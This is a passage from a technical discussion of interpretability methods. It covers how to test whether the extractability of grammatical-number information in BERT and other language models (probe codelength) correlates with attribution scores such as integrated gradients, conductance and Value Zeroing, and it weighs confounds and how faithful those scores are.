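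In the fine-tuned model, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and cue alignment was also higher at those layers. This is more convincing because a steady trend with depth wouldn't explain it. But these are only two layers, and the paper doesn't report a test of whether layer-to-layer changes in compression and cue alignment match in general.

A robust correlation would show that BERT uses the cue to build the masked word's vector at the layers where number becomes easier to extract, which would explain how information about number gets into the vector. It wouldn't show that the prediction depends on this information, because Value Zeroing measures changes in a layer's vector, not in the model's output.

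### Sentences and token positions

Comparing sentences at a single layer holds depth constant and provides thousands of data points instead of twelve. This comparison tests whether attribution to the subject correlates with the amount of information about grammatical number at the verb.

For each sentence, a researcher calculates how much of F comes from the subject, using integrated gradients. Codelength is a sum over individual labels, so each sentence also has its own cost in bits. If singular and plural are equally common and the probe gives the correct number a probability p, the vector at the verb's position has provided

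1 + log₂ p

bits about that label. This is 0.93 bits if p is 0.95 and 0.26 bits if p is 0.6. It would be best to use one trained probe and new sentences for this, because the online code encodes its early blocks with worse probes than its later ones, which would add differences that have nothing to do with the sentences.

A high correlation would suggest that the number information at the verb comes from the subject, but differences in sentence difficulty could also produce one. A long distance between subject and verb, or another noun in between, might reduce both the attribution and the information. The researcher could control for this by comparing only sentences with the same structure and length. The model's confidence can also contribute to the correlation. By completeness, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they tend to be larger when the model is more confident. Using the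 subject's share of the total attribution avoids this.

A correlation near zero means little if the probe is almost certain about every sentence, because there is hardly any variation to explain. Choosing an earlier layer, where the probe is less certain, would help. A negative correlation would be more interesting because it could mean that when the verb's position lacks information about number, the model takes that information directly from the subject at a later layer.

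The data points can also be token positions within a sentence. One would compare the information about grammatical number in each token's vector at one layer with the conductance through that token. A high correlation would suggest that the model relies on the copies of the information that are easiest to read. If "these" in "these pictures" encodes number as clearly as "pictures" but has no conductance, the model seems not to use that copy for this prediction.

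### Properties, checkpoints and models

The third design is the closest to a general test of whether extractability predicts use. For each property, it compares the compression with the share of conductance through that property's subspace.

Since compression isn't comparable across properties with different labels, the bits saved relative to the entropy of the labels would be a better measure. Properties with many labels also tend to occupy larger subspaces, which carry more conductance even when their directions are random. The correlation also has to include many more properties than the six in the amnesic probing study.

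Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison using attribution to a probe. They trained linear probes on the contributions of attention heads in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to recognise 16 relations between people, places and things. A linear probe's score is a sum of weights times inputs, so it can be divided exactly among the heads. Performance varied widely across relations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to and 40% for "part of".

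Probes were more precise for relations where fewer heads accounted for 95% of the total absolute contribution. Popovič and Färber state that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation, and that the concentration in a few heads is a property of the trained probe. They suggest that this concentration could help predict how well a probe works when labelled test data are scarce. To say anything about whether the model uses the information, one would have to repeat the comparison with attribution scores for the model's next-word prediction.

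Training time can confound a comparison across checkpoints, just as depth can across layers. Early in training, compression and attribution may both rise because the model is improving at everything, so it is better to correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next. For separately trained models, shares of F are safer than raw scores because models differ in the scale of their outputs. A negative correlation across models is plausible, because word overlap was easier to extract from several debiased models in the previous section even though they relied on it less.

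### When the attribution scores are wrong

All three designs assume that the attribution scores reflect what the model does. Errors in the scores make real relationships look weaker. Suppose a layer's true effect on the output matches its compression perfectly, but the attribution scores correlate only 0.3 with the true effect. The scores will then also correlate only 0.3 with compression, far below the 0.58 that twelve independent layers require. A correlation near zero is therefore ambiguous until someone has tested the scores.

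The results of such tests depend on the method and the model. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from an image-recognition network and compared the drop in its output with the filters' attribution scores. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours gradient times activation. Removing an average of 3.7 filters with high conductance was enough to change the network's answer.

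The results were much weaker on BERT. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* blanks out one word at a time and measures how much the probability of the correct form drops. Value Zeroing, combined over all layers, correlated best with this drop, but only at 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. In one example, blanking out the subject "pictures" removed nearly all of the correct form's probability, but the gradient-based methods gave high scores to "hat", a noun with the wrong grammatical number.

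Sun and colleagues reversed the usual comparison by using codelength to test whether the top five attribution scores reveal if a model answered from the prompt or from memory. When the prompt contradicted the model's memory, scores from integrated gradients removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used, as did attention weights. Feature ablation, which masks one word at a time, typically removed about 20%. A method that uses the attention head with the strongest effect on the answer removed about 17%.

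These figures may understate what integrated gradients can do. Sun and colleagues approximated the integral with ten steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 gradient calculations that Sundararajan and colleagues mention, and the scores outside the top five might contain additional information. Still, integrated gradients and attention had both done well on standard tests of faithfulness, so doing well on such a test doesn't guarantee that the scores can be used to answer the question at hand.

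The lengths of the vectors can also distort the scores. In Llama and many other recent models, the last layer's output is rescaled to a standard length before the model scores the next word. Doubling the vector before this step doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient is at right angles to the vector, and gradient times activation adds up to almost exactly zero. The last layer therefore scores near zero even though the prediction depends entirely on it. Conductance avoids this problem because it follows changes from the baseline. With Value Zeroing, removing one token's contribution hardly changes a vector's direction if the vector entering the layer is very long, so the raw scores can shrink with depth in models whose vectors grow. Dividing each token's scores by their sum, as the BERT study did, removes this overall trend.

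A researcher can test the scores on a few hundred sentences. For "The pictures of Martha", the researcher would replace the vector of "Martha" at layer 3 with the one from "The picture of Martha", run the later layers, and measure how far F falls. In the invented model, the conductance at that position is 4, so F should fall by about 4 if the later layers are close to linear. If the predicted and measured changes disagree across sentences and layers, the measured changes are the better ones to correlate with codelength.
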